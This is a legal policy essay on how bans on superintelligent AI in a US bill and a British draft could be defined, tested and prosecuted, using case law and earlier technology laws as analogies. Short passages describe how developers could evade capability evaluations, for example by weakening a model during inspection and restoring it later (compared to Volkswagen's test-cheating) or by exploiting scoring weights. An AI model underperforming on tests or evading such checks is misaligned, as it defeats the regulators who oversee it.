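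The scheme specifies which human sets the standard and which domains count, both of which the American bill leaves open. But developers could easily exploit its equal weights. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A system with that same zero and perfect scores on the other nine abilities would score 90. Under a limit of 95, a developer could sell it, and customers could connect it to their own memory system.

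The ten abilities also describe a capable mind in general and do not include hacking. Because the scale stops at 100, it could support a ban on human-level AI but not a separate ban on superintelligence.

### When models outgrow a test

AI models also get close to the maximum score on other tests, often within a few years. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their MMLU results. METR expanded its task list in January, and its *Progress Report* (2026) described the list as "nearly saturated" by the end of February.

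A test's inability to distinguish among high scorers matters less for a fixed prohibition than for research. A breath test that could not tell a very drunk driver from an even drunker one would still show that both were over the limit. Likewise, a legal limit of 80% on MMLU would still identify models above it after every new model scored 90%, but it would then ban all new models.

Saturation is a much bigger problem for limits that are meant to rise, such as the ones Altman and Brockman want. For each new limit, the regulator has to write and check tasks that are too hard for current models, and finish before models can do them. Perplexity has an advantage here because it has no maximum score. But some text is unpredictable, so loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows exactly how low it can go. Near that minimum, a tiny change in loss could reflect a large change in capability or none.

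### Who holds the questions

A manufacturer that knows a test in advance can design a product to pass it without meeting the standard in normal use, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. The company installed software that detected laboratory emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they were running. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on real journeys.

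Clause 25 of ControlAI's May 2026 draft would give British inspectors a similar advantage. An inspector could require a company to provide access to any AI system, including its tools, and could operate and test it. The inspector could order the company not to watch or record the evaluation, except where strictly necessary to provide technical help, and not to keep or copy the evaluation's design, contents or detailed results. The minister could publish only general conclusions that did not reveal how the test worked. Refusing access without a reasonable excuse would be an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

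Keeping the test questions secret would make it much harder to train a model to fail particular ones, but a company could still weaken a model across a whole subject and reverse the change later. The secrecy would also be hard to enforce if the model ran on the company's own servers, because every question would pass through them. Inspectors could run the model on their own computers instead, but then the company would have to hand over its most valuable secret, the model's weights.

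At a trial, the secrecy would be a problem for the prosecution. A British driver who gives a blood sample can ask for part of it and have another laboratory test it. An AI company would want the same chance to check the questions, the marking and the number of attempts. Allowing this would show the company the test, and the inspectors would need a new one for the next case. If the court refused, the jury would have to trust a score that the defence could not examine.

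ControlAI's draft would let either side dispute the test thresholds in clause 13, so a score would not settle the matter. A prosecutor could explain that a log-perplexity of 0.90 came from a trick with tab characters, and a developer could explain that 0.69 came from an unusual way of dividing up words. This protects against gaming and accidents of measurement, but courts would again need the expert witnesses that a score was supposed to replace.

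## How exact must a criminal law be?

Judges in the United States can strike down a criminal law for being too vague. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, but human rights law gives them other ways to deal with a vague one. Neither country requires a criminal law to be as precise as a test score. Courts regularly convict people under laws that use words such as "reasonable" and "dangerous", and a law is not invalid just because expert witnesses disagree about a particular case.

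American lawyers call their rule the vagueness doctrine. It comes from the Constitution's guarantee that the government will not take away anyone's liberty without due process of law.

### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

Richard Grayned joined a protest outside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, and a court convicted him under a city ordinance against noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court explained that vague laws are unfair because they trap people who had no warning that they were doing wrong, and because they leave police officers, judges and juries to make policy case by case.

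The Court nevertheless upheld the noise ordinance. The justices accepted that nobody can write laws with "mathematical certainty". People can usually tell whether a noise has interrupted a lesson, and the Court read "tends to disturb" as covering only interruptions that had happened or were about to happen.

A California law required people who wandered the streets to show "credible and reliable" identification when a police officer asked for it. Officers stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times under the law in less than two years. The U.S. Supreme Court struck it down in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) because it left the officer on the spot to decide what counted as credible. The Court described the need for guidelines on enforcement as the more important part of the vagueness doctrine.

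The American bill's list of precursor characteristics is open to a similar complaint. If today's models already have some of the listed traits, as the sponsors' press release suggests, every leading developer would be breaking the law from the first day, and the Justice Department would choose which to prosecute. Cappelletti reports that President Trump is at odds with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk over government oversight of AI. A company whose chief executive had annoyed a president might reasonably worry that this could affect the department's choice.

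A law can be broad without being vague. A law that plainly banned every model on the market would give developers adequate notice. The unqualified word "automate", which Reason criticised, makes the bill harsher but also clearer. The words "greatly accelerate" are more open to a vagueness challenge.

### Businesses, penalties and the state of mind

The Illinois village of Hoffman Estates required shops to get a licence before selling anything "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. Flipside, a shop that sold smoking accessories, records and jewellery, challenged the rule before the village had enforced it. The shop lost in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982). A prosecutor in an AI case would quote the Supreme Court's reasons.

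The Court tolerates more vagueness when the penalty is civil, and in business regulation, because companies have to plan carefully, can look up the law in advance and can often ask an official what a rule means. A mental element can also make up for some vagueness, since a shopkeeper who knowingly markets a pipe for smoking cannabis should expect to need the licence.

AI companies fit this description well. They can afford extensive legal advice, and the American bill's requirement to submit plans before development would give them an official to ask. But Hoffman Estates could only fine a shop $500, while the bill's maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. The bill would also apply to any person who possesses a banned system, including a student who downloaded a model's weights and has no lawyer to consult.

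The mental element helps only if the accused could understand what they had to know or intend to be guilty. Flipside's owners could, because they knew what cannabis was. Limiting a ban to developers who knowingly risk building "superintelligence" does not help them tell which systems the word covers.

### The imagined burglary

Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun after an earlier felony conviction, a crime that then usually carried up to ten years in prison. The Armed Career Criminal Act raised the minimum to 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The Act listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, and added a catch-all for other crimes that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". The government argued that the catch-all covered Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

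Under the Court's earlier decisions, judges had to ignore what the offender had done and consider the "ordinary case" of the crime. With burglary, for example, they had to imagine whether a typical burglar breaks into an occupied house at night or an empty one by day. They then had to decide whether the imagined crime was risky enough, but the Act did not specify how much risk it required. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Court held that the two uncertainties together made the catch-all void. It had tried to settle the meaning four times before, and lower courts still disagreed.

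*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended the ruling to immigration law. The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident from the Philippines, after two burglary convictions in California. It relied on a law covering any felony that "by its nature" involved a substantial risk that the offender would use force. The Court struck the law down by five votes to four because judges had to imagine a typical case of the crime and then decide whether it was risky enough, without a clear threshold.

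In both decisions, the Court took care to protect ordinary laws about risk. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Johnson* that the justices did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to "real-world conduct". In a reckless driving case, for example, the jury considers what a particular driver did on a particular road and doesn't have to imagine the average reckless driver.

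### Does "disempowering humanity" have the same fault?

A company charged under the American bill's power test could argue that the test has the same flaw as the law in *Johnson*. The test covers a system with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. No system has done this, so a jury would have to imagine the attempt, including how many copies of the model took part and how soon anyone noticed. It would then have to decide how likely success must be for the capabilities to count as "sufficient".

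The prosecution would reply that the jury is judging a real system. Witnesses can describe what the model did in tests, and the defence can cross-examine them. Courts also decide hypothetical questions, such as whether a bomb that failed to explode could have killed someone. In *United States v. Davis* (2019), the government tried to save a law like the one in *Dimaya* by having juries consider what the defendant had actually done. The Court refused because the law's wording did not allow that test, not because the test would be too vague.

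The reply is the better argument, but it doesn't deal with every uncertainty. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Court distinguished a fact that is hard to prove from "the indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is". Only the second makes a law vague. Suppose two experts disagree about whether the army would notice an attack in time. That is a dispute about facts, and a jury that cannot resolve it should acquit. Now suppose they agree that the model's chance of success is 1% but disagree about whether 1% is "sufficient". More evidence won't settle this, because they disagree about what the law means.

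A judge could deal with this by telling the jury that "sufficient" means more likely than not to succeed. "Disempowerment" would be harder to define, since even a system that rigged one election would have taken some power away from people. Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary broadened the word further by including "undermining" the US government, which politicians also accuse newspapers of doing.

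The comparison with human performance is more open to a vagueness challenge. Two experts could agree on every score a model had received and still disagree about whether it exceeds people in "most domains or tasks", because the reported wording doesn't specify which people or domains count. This is much closer to the indeterminacy that the Court described in *Williams*.

Courts sometimes rescue a vague law by narrowing it. Jeffrey Skilling, the former chief executive of Enron, challenged a law against depriving people of "honest services". In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited the law to bribes and kickbacks, which everyone agreed it covered, and so avoided striking it down. A court might similarly limit a ban on superintelligence to systems that beat leading experts at nearly everything. The ban would survive, but it would start to apply much later than its sponsors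 want.

The weakest phrase in the bill is probably "could lead to", in the definition of a precursor characteristic. If the six traits on the list are only examples, the phrase is a catch-all attached to a list, as in *Johnson*. Better memory, better planning or a gift for mathematics could each lead to superintelligence. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so no past cases show which traits matter. A court could strike out the catch-all and keep the six named traits, just as burglary and arson stayed in the Armed Career Criminal Act after *Johnson*. Prosecutors would lose little, because the named traits already cover so much.

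### Certainty in British law

An Act of Parliament is valid in Britain however vague it is. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, judges must interpret legislation to fit the European Convention on Human Rights as far as they can. If they can't, a senior court can declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, but the Act stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it.

Courts can usually quash regulations that ministers make under an Act. ControlAI's draft leaves the description of precursor skills and the list of required precautions to such regulations, so a vague description would be more open to legal challenge than a vague clause in the bill.

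Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights reads it as also requiring that people be able to work out, with legal advice if necessary, what would make them guilty. The court expects more care from professionals. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague for him to know whether he could sell products such as vitamin C. The court rejected the complaint because, with proper advice, he should have seen that he was running a real risk of prosecution. The US Supreme Court had said much the same about businesses like the one in *Hoffman Estates v Flipside* (1982).

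English courts have applied Article 7 to crimes with very general definitions. Two junior doctors failed to recognise a serious infection in a patient after a knee operation, and the patient died. A jury convicted them of manslaughter by gross negligence. Their lawyers argued that the crime was circular, because it left the jury to decide whether the negligence was bad enough to be criminal. In *R v Misra* (2004), the Court of Appeal disagreed, because the jury decides whether the negligence was gross, and if it was, the crime follows. The court held that the law needs sufficient rather than absolute certainty.

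*R v Rimmington* (2005) shows how English judges can use the requirement that criminal law be certain to limit a crime without abolishing it. Prosecutors charged Anthony Rimmington with public nuisance for posting 538 racially offensive packages to different people. In a case heard with his, Harry Goldstein had posted an envelope containing salt to a friend as a joke, and the salt leaked in a sorting office, where staff feared it was anthrax. The House of Lords held that public nuisance was clear enough as long as courts kept to its established definition, which requires an injury suffered by the public in common. Sending separate packages to different people did not meet that definition. Goldstein was not guilty because he neither knew nor should have known that the salt would leak.

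The British definition of superintelligence, which refers to "serious damage" to national security, would probably pass this test. A jury that can decide whether a doctor's negligence was gross can also decide whether damage would be serious. Judges would be more likely to interpret the doubtful parts narrowly than to declare the whole definition incompatible. The same standard would apply to any law ministers wrote themselves. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government had not ruled out narrower measures against national security risks.

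### Intention in the British draft

Clause 7 of ControlAI's May draft creates an offence of intention and an offence of recklessness, with the same maximum sentence. A person commits the intentional offence by engaging in activities "designed to develop, or facilitate the development of" a superintelligence.

This is broader than it sounds, because clause 7(2) counts any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill as facilitating superintelligence. If a security company trained a model to break into networks so that it could find the holes before criminals did, the prosecution would have to prove that the company meant to make the model much better at hacking, but not that anyone there had ever thought about superintelligence.

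Under clause 7(3), the company could not defend itself by showing that it intended the work to bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code or that the work was a sideline to other research. In the United States, Casar has also criticised voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk, telling reporters that this "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call.

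These exclusions apply only to the intentional offence. A company accused of recklessness could still rely on a voluntary precaution, as long as the precaution was any good.

### What counts as reckless

English criminal law generally treats people as reckless only if they noticed a risk and unreasonably took it. The House of Lords adopted this rule for criminal damage in *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, had set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage without realising that the fire would spread. The Lords quashed their convictions and abandoned the rule from *R v Caldwell* (1981), under which a person who gave no thought to an obvious risk was also reckless.

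Clause 8 would bring back much of the *Caldwell* rule. It requires a "substantial risk" that the person's activities could develop a superintelligence or facilitate its development. The person must have gone ahead despite the risk, or "failed to give due consideration" to it, where a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. Clause 8 is fairer than *Caldwell*, which made no allowance for children, because it compares the accused with someone of equal knowledge.

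There is a good reason to go back to something like the older rule. If the law punished people only for taking risks they had noticed, a laboratory that carefully studied the dangers and published warnings would give prosecutors evidence against itself, while one that ran no tests would have a defence.

The presumptions are harder to justify. Under clause 8(2), a court must presume a substantial risk if the person's activities have resulted in a material improvement in a precursor skill, or have a material connection with one. Because the improvement may appear only after the work is finished, a risk that nobody could have estimated in January could become "substantial" in June, when the test results arrive.

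The draft also leaves unclear whether the accused can rebut this presumption. Clause 8(3), which deals with missed precautions, applies only "in the absence of evidence to the contrary". Clause 8(2) lacks those words, and a prosecutor would argue that the drafters left them out on purpose. The defence would answer that presumptions can normally be rebutted and that courts tend to read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused.

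The defence could also cite *R v Lambert* (2001), about a drugs offence that carried up to life imprisonment. The law required the accused to "prove" that he had not known what was in his bag. A majority of the House of Lords thought he should only have to produce some evidence of this, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. The defence would probably win the argument over clause 8(2), but Parliament could settle the matter by copying eight words from the next subsection.

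Under clause 8(3), a developer's failure to take a precaution that the regulations require is enough to establish reckless disregard, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The failure must have happened at the time of the alleged offence and have a material connection with the risk. Once prosecutors have proved that a model's hacking improved and that its developer missed a relevant precaution, they may have little else to prove, because the draft presumes both the substantial risk and the fault. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment, although missing a precaution is punishable only by a fine when prosecutors charge it as a separate offence.

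Clause 8(4) gives the accused some basis for a defence, because the court must consider any extra precautions they took, how far they could have foreseen the risk, and whether they ignored warnings or test results. Extra precautions count only if they were meant to prevent a superintelligence from being built. Filtering hacking manuals out of the training data would help the defence, but a secure facility for holding a finished superintelligence would not.

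### Engineers and executives

Under clause 22, anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in activities that contribute to it, is guilty of the same offence. If a company acted recklessly, the prosecution would not have to prove that an engineer who worked on the model was reckless too.

An individual has a defence, but must show all of the following:

- They had no intention of taking part in activities that would or might amount to an offence or contribute to one.
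- They could not reasonably have known that they were taking part in such activities.
- They took all reasonable steps to make sure that they were not.

The word "might" makes this defence very hard for researchers to use. An accountant could plausibly not have known that a training run might contribute to an offence. An engineer who prepared the programming exercises could hardly claim this, because people in that job know that a model trained on code might also learn to attack it. The company itself cannot use the defence.

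Clause 17 requires the judge to consider a person's role and seniority at sentencing, so a junior engineer would be very unlikely to get a life sentence. But the engineer would still have a conviction for helping to develop superintelligence.

### Fault in the American bill

The American bill also punishes recklessness, though probably in a narrower sense. Unless a statute defines the word differently, American criminal courts usually take it to mean consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. On that reading, a developer who never thought about the risk would have a defence in the United States but might be guilty under the British draft.

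Convicting someone of an attempt normally requires proof of intent, so the bill's penalties for attempts would apply to a company that tried to build a superintelligence and failed, but not to one that only risked building one. The summary by Sanders and Casar contains no presumption of risk and no separate defence for employees.

Recklessness combines badly with "could lead to". Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model will be unusually good at planning, and a 10% chance that such planning would lead to superintelligence. The chance of both is

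0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

and nothing in the reported wording indicates whether that is a substantial risk. With one of the six listed traits, a prosecutor could probably skip the second step and prove only that the developer disregarded the risk of the trait itself.

### A coding model that learns to hack

Suppose a London laboratory trains a model to write software. Its previous model could break into 12 of 100 practice networks without human help. The laboratory does nothing to encourage hacking in the new model, but tests in June show that it can break into 47. The laboratory keeps training it for another month. A prosecutor then charges the company with recklessness under clause 7. (These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the Home Secretary has already made the regulations on precursor skills and precautions.)

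The prosecutor has chosen recklessness because the laboratory designed its training to improve programming, not hacking, so intention is hard to prove. Recklessness requires proof of a substantial risk, and the quickest way to establish one is to prove a material improvement in hacking skill and rely on the presumption.

A rise from 12 to 47 looks material by any standard, but the draft does not specify what the new model must improve on. The prosecutor would compare it with the laboratory's previous model. The defence might compare it with a rival's model that is already on sale and breaks into 60 of the same networks, and argue that the new model added nothing to what people could already do. If the laboratory trained the new model from scratch, the defence could also argue that it was a different system and that nothing had "improved". The draft's definition of "material" refers to an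 increase in "the AI system's capacity", which helps the defence a little. But that definition applies only to clause 13, and clause 8 does not define the term.

If the court accepted that there was an improvement, the defence would try to rebut the presumption of risk. Its experts would testify that a model that can break into half of a set of practice networks is nowhere near able to disable the police or the army. The prosecutor would answer that the law requires only a risk of facilitating superintelligence, and that the laboratory or someone else might build on this model.

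The prosecution must also prove fault. The laboratory would say that it was teaching a model to program and had no reason to expect the jump. Clause 13 makes this less convincing, because it requires the regulations to deal with abilities that are likely to carry over into a precursor skill. If those regulations named programming as one of them, the laboratory could hardly call the result a surprise. The verdict might then depend on whether it had followed every required precaution and on how the court read clause 8(2):

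| | The laboratory took every required precaution | The laboratory missed a relevant precaution |
|---|---|---|
| **It may rebut the presumption of risk** | The prosecution must prove fault, and the laboratory can dispute the risk | The laboratory can dispute the risk and offer evidence that it acted responsibly |
| **It may not rebut the presumption** | The prosecution must still prove fault | The laboratory is guilty unless there is evidence that it acted responsibly |

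The extra month of training in July is the prosecutor's best evidence. Under clause 10, a person who continues an offence commits it again each day, so the prosecutor could drop the charge for the period before the tests and concentrate on July. By then the laboratory knew about the 47 networks, and clause 8(4) requires the court to consider any failure to act on test results. The laboratory's best answer would be that it spent July training the model to refuse to hack. The prosecutor would reply that the model still had the ability to hack.

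If the laboratory had stopped in June and kept the model on its servers, the July charge would probably fail. The British draft bans developing, deploying and operating a superintelligence, but it has no offence of merely possessing a model with a precursor skill. The laboratory might also have reported itself. Clause 23 requires ministers to set up a scheme to encourage accident reports from developers who can show that they took prescribed measures. Ministers would have six months from Royal Assent to do this, but the offences would take effect after three, so there might be no scheme for up to three months.

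The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, so a company with a turnover of £2 billion could be fined £200 million. The court would also have to confiscate the model's weights and order them destroyed, unless it needed them as evidence or for an investigation.

The same laboratory in California would be worse off under the American bill. Its old model might already be illegal, since the bill bans any system that displays a listed trait, and breaking into 12 networks arguably displays one. The increase to 47 networks would matter mainly as proof of what the laboratory knew. Stopping in June would not be enough, because the bill also bans possession.

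The vagueness doctrine would probably not protect this laboratory. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot challenge it as vague when applied to others. A model that breaks into 47 networks clearly can hack. A developer whose model had broken into one network, in one of a hundred attempts, would have a much stronger vagueness challenge.

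## How have earlier laws drawn a line around a technology?

Legislatures have had to define machine guns, human embryos, illegal drugs, chemical weapons and dangerous viruses, often in laws that carry prison sentences. Usually someone came up with something the drafters had not foreseen, and a court or a minister had to decide whether the law covered it. The same will happen with any ban on AI capabilities, probably sooner, because AI changes faster than guns or drugs do.

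### The machine gun and the bump stock

Congress restricted machine guns in 1934, when gangsters were robbing banks with them. The law defines a machine gun by how it works rather than how fast it fires. It covers a weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot" by "a single function of the trigger", a definition the US Supreme Court applied in *Garland v. Cargill* (2024).

A bump stock is an accessory that lets a semi-automatic rifle slide back and forth as it fires. The recoil carries the trigger away from the shooter's finger, and steady pressure from the other hand brings it forward again, so the rifle keeps firing while the finger stays still. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Cargill* gives the speeds:

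| Weapon | Rounds a minute |
|---|---|
| Semi-automatic rifle, ordinary shooter | About 60 |
| Semi-automatic rifle, professional sport shooter | Up to 180 |
| Semi-automatic rifle with a bump stock | 400 to 800 |
| M16 military rifle in automatic mode | 700 to 950 |

The federal firearms bureau had concluded more than ten times that rifles with bump stocks were not machine guns. After a gunman used such rifles to kill 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in October 2017, the bureau reversed its position and gave owners 90 days to destroy their bump stocks or hand them in. Michael Cargill handed in two and sued. The Supreme Court ruled for him, six to three, because the rifle's trigger still resets between shots. Justice Samuel Alito, who voted with the majority, accepted that the Congress that passed the machine gun law in 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and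 a rifle with a bump stock. But he wrote that the text was clear and that Congress could amend it. Bills to amend the law had been stalling since 2017.

A ban on AI systems that alter their own weights would be a law of this type. An expert could check whether a system does this, but a developer could get round the ban by freezing the weights and letting the system rewrite its scaffolding.

The majority pointed out that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire, which would have been a capability ban for guns. But a shooter can bump-fire an unmodified rifle by hooking a finger through a belt loop, so a limit of 400 rounds a minute might cover millions of ordinary rifles unless the law specified who was shooting and how. People drafting an AI capability ban have the same problem, because a model's score depends on its tools and the tester's skill.

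The 1934 law also covers parts designed and intended for converting a weapon into a machine gun, and this provision would transfer well to AI. An AI law could similarly cover software sold for giving a lawful model a banned capability. The comparison with guns ends there, because a gunsmith can open up a rifle and point to the trigger, but nobody can point to the part of a model's weights that produces a banned capability.

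### The embryo that nobody fertilised

Britain's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires a licence to create or keep a human embryo outside the body. It originally defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". Parliament also tried to outlaw cloning by forbidding anyone to replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell. But the scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 put a nucleus into an egg instead. Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains that the clause therefore did not cover the technique it was written to stop. The definition of an embryo seemed not to cover it either, because the egg had not been fertilised.

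A minister told the House of Lords that the government believed the Act covered cloned embryos anyway, and that its lawyers had agreed in 1997 (Hansard, 2001). Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance argued in court that it did not, and the High Court agreed with him on 15 November 2001. Less than three weeks later, Parliament passed an emergency Act banning the placing of a cloned embryo in a woman.

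Quintavalle lost on appeal in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, where the House of Lords held in 2003 that judges should read a statute in the light of the problem Parliament was trying to solve. Lord Bingham warned that strict literalism would force drafters to provide for every contingency. Emily Jackson, a lawyer and member of the embryo regulator, explains the reasoning in Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*. In 1990 nobody thought an embryo could exist without fertilisation, so Parliament could not have been choosing between ways of making one. The Lords read the words about fertilisation as setting the point at which the law starts to protect an embryo. *Shoddy judgement from law lords*, an article from the losing side, objected that this reading would extend the law to whatever embryologists thought of next.

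American judges in *Cargill* refused to extend an old definition to a device with much the same effect as those it covered, while British judges in *Quintavalle* were willing to read an old definition more broadly. The sponsors of the American AI bill should therefore assume that courts will apply their words literally. ControlAI's drafters can expect a more generous reading, and clause 1 of their bill states its purpose, which a judge can use to interpret the rest. But *Quintavalle* was about who needed a licence, and a judge would be warier of a generous reading that exposed somebody to life imprisonment.

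The 2003 ruling settled cloning, but in November 2006 researchers in London and Newcastle raised a new problem when they applied to put human genetic material into animal eggs. The regulator thought the result would count as a human embryo unless someone could prove that it could never be viable. In 2007 the House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology called this circular, because the only conclusive test was to implant the embryo in a woman, which was illegal. A prosecutor who had to prove that a model could overthrow a government would face the same problem, since the only conclusive test would be illegal.

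Parliament then rewrote the Act so that, since October 2009, the definition has not depended on fertilisation. Ministers can extend it by regulations when science or medicine makes that desirable, but not to anything that contains animal DNA, which a separate section covers. In June 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics noted that embryo-like structures grown from stem cells still fall outside the law, and asked for amendments. It did not want ministers to treat them as embryos, because a similar interpretation of the law in Australia had effectively halted the research.

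The Act's most durable line is its limit on keeping embryos. No licence can allow anyone to keep one after the primitive streak appears, an early sign that a body is taking shape. The Act presumes that this happens within 14 days, so a laboratory can follow the limit by counting days, without arguing about biology. A capability ban could pair an ability with a compute threshold in the same way, so that passing the threshold counted as having the ability. But the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, whereas human embryos develop on much the same timetable as they always have. The 14-day limit also hindered scientists little for decades, since until recently nobody could keep an embryo alive that long.

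### Drugs that resemble banned drugs

Underground chemists used to avoid drug laws by slightly changing a banned molecule. Congress responded in 1986 with the Analogue Act, which covers substances "substantially similar" to banned ones. Writing on SCOTUSblog, Little explains that a substance must be similar in both its chemical structure and its effect on people.

A jury convicted Stephen McFadden for selling "bath salts", a synthetic stimulant. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court sent the case back because the prosecution had to prove more about what he knew. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015) explains that prosecutors can show either that the seller knew the substance was controlled or that he knew the specific features that made it an analogue. Under the second option, a chemist who understands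 the molecule and its effects is guilty even if he has never heard of the Act. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) predicted that the ruling would make some dealers harder to convict.

The knowledge rule would work well for AI. A developer who had read test results showing that a model could break into networks would know the relevant features, even without agreeing that they made the model a "precursor". The rule is again weak against developers who run no tests.

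Similarity itself is less useful for regulating AI. If a regulator banned one particular model, an analogue rule could cover a retrained version of it or a small model distilled from its outputs. But most frontier models, including harmless ones, share a basic design, so a court could learn very little about what a new model can do from its similar structure. The 1986 Act also worked because Congress already had a list of drugs, while a law against superintelligence has no banned example to start from.

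Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 is probably the nearest thing to a capability ban already in force. It covers any substance "capable of producing a psychoactive effect", whether or not it resembles a drug already banned. That definition alone would cover tea, but the Act is tolerable because it exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine, food and medicines, and because it punishes making and selling but generally not possession. Most of the early problems came from the exemptions. In 2017, trials of people accused of supplying nitrous oxide collapsed when judges accepted that the gas was a medicine. The Court of Appeal later rejected that argument.

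The American AI bill has a similarly broad list of traits but also bans possession, and the published accounts of it do not mention exemptions like these. A drafter could add them, for example for defensive security tools. Proof would still be harder than with drugs, because a chemist can usually predict what a new stimulant will do from how it acts on the brain, and thousands of people may already have taken it.

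### Chemical weapons and the purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines toxic chemicals broadly, as any chemicals that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through their action on life processes. These chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. Their types and quantities must also fit that purpose.

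The Convention also has three lists of chemicals, but it uses them to determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may check. A chemical that isn't listed can still count as a chemical weapon. Chlorine is unlisted because waterworks and factories use so much of it, yet anyone who drops it on a town has used a chemical weapon. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 was also unlisted at the time, but the attack still broke the Convention. Member states added that family of chemicals to the lists the following year.

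This division of labour between a list and a general rule is the best thing an AI law could borrow, because the list can be short and precise if the rule catches whatever it misses. The quantities test is also useful because it lets investigators infer purpose from facts. They would have reason to question a firm that holds tonnes of a mustard gas ingredient but has no customers for ink or dye. A similar test for AI would give them reason to question a translation company whose model was trained mostly on breaking into computers.

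Purpose is a poor test for superintelligence. Sarin does no harm until someone releases it, deliberately or by accident, but the bills' supporters worry about a system that its makers build for good reasons and then cannot control. A purpose test would exempt those makers.

A definition this broad also tempts prosecutors to use it against minor crimes. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on the doorknob, car and mailbox of a woman who was having a child with Bond's husband. The woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the law's wording did cover what she had done. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled for Bond because it did not believe Congress had meant the law to cover an ordinary local crime. A student who has a hacking model for pranks might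 likewise need a court to read an AI law narrowly.

### Lists that an official can change

American drug law lets the Attorney General add substances to its lists, called schedules, without a new Act of Congress. The ordinary procedure took six to twelve months in the 1980s, and makers of new drugs took advantage of the delay. In 1984 Congress created a faster procedure, which let the Attorney General list a drug temporarily, on 30 days' notice, if this was necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The listing lasted a year and could be extended by six months.

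Daniel and Lyrissa Touby made a stimulant called "Euphoria" in a home laboratory, and prosecutors charged them after a temporary order had made it illegal. They argued that only Congress could create a crime. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Touby v. United States* (1991). Congress had told the Attorney General what to consider, including the pattern of abuse and the risk to public health, and had limited how long an order could last. The justices left open whether Congress must give more guidance when it delegates power in criminal matters, because this law would have met even that stricter standard. They also noted that a defendant could challenge the order at trial.

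Congress could probably give a Department of Artificial Intelligence a similar power over precursor characteristics. Congress would need to say what makes a characteristic a precursor, and "could lead to superintelligence" gives little guidance compared with the drug law.

Speed would matter even more than it does with drugs. METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months, so over a listing procedure of six to twelve months they would grow by a factor of between

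2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3 and 2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

so a description written at the start might be badly out of date by the end.

A drug is also easier to list precisely than a capability such as "the ability to deceive humans", which does not refer to one thing. The chemical name of the Toubys' drug, "4-methylaminorex", refers to a single molecule that any competent laboratory can identify. An official could achieve the same precision by listing individual models, each with a digital fingerprint of its weights. But changing a single weight would change the fingerprint, so the regulator would need a rule covering near-copies, like the analogue rule Congress passed for drugs in 1986.

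### What an experiment is expected to produce

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and some virologists use it to make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The US government tries to identify such experiments before they begin. In October 2014 it paused funding for work that scientists could reasonably anticipate would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more contagious among them through the air. In 2017 a framework replaced the pause with expert review of projects "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic.

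This is close to what a capability ban needs, because the thing a developer wants to make does not exist yet. Reviewers judge a plan on the evidence available at the time, so nobody has to build the dangerous object to find out whether it was forbidden, which is a great advantage over the power test in the American AI bill.

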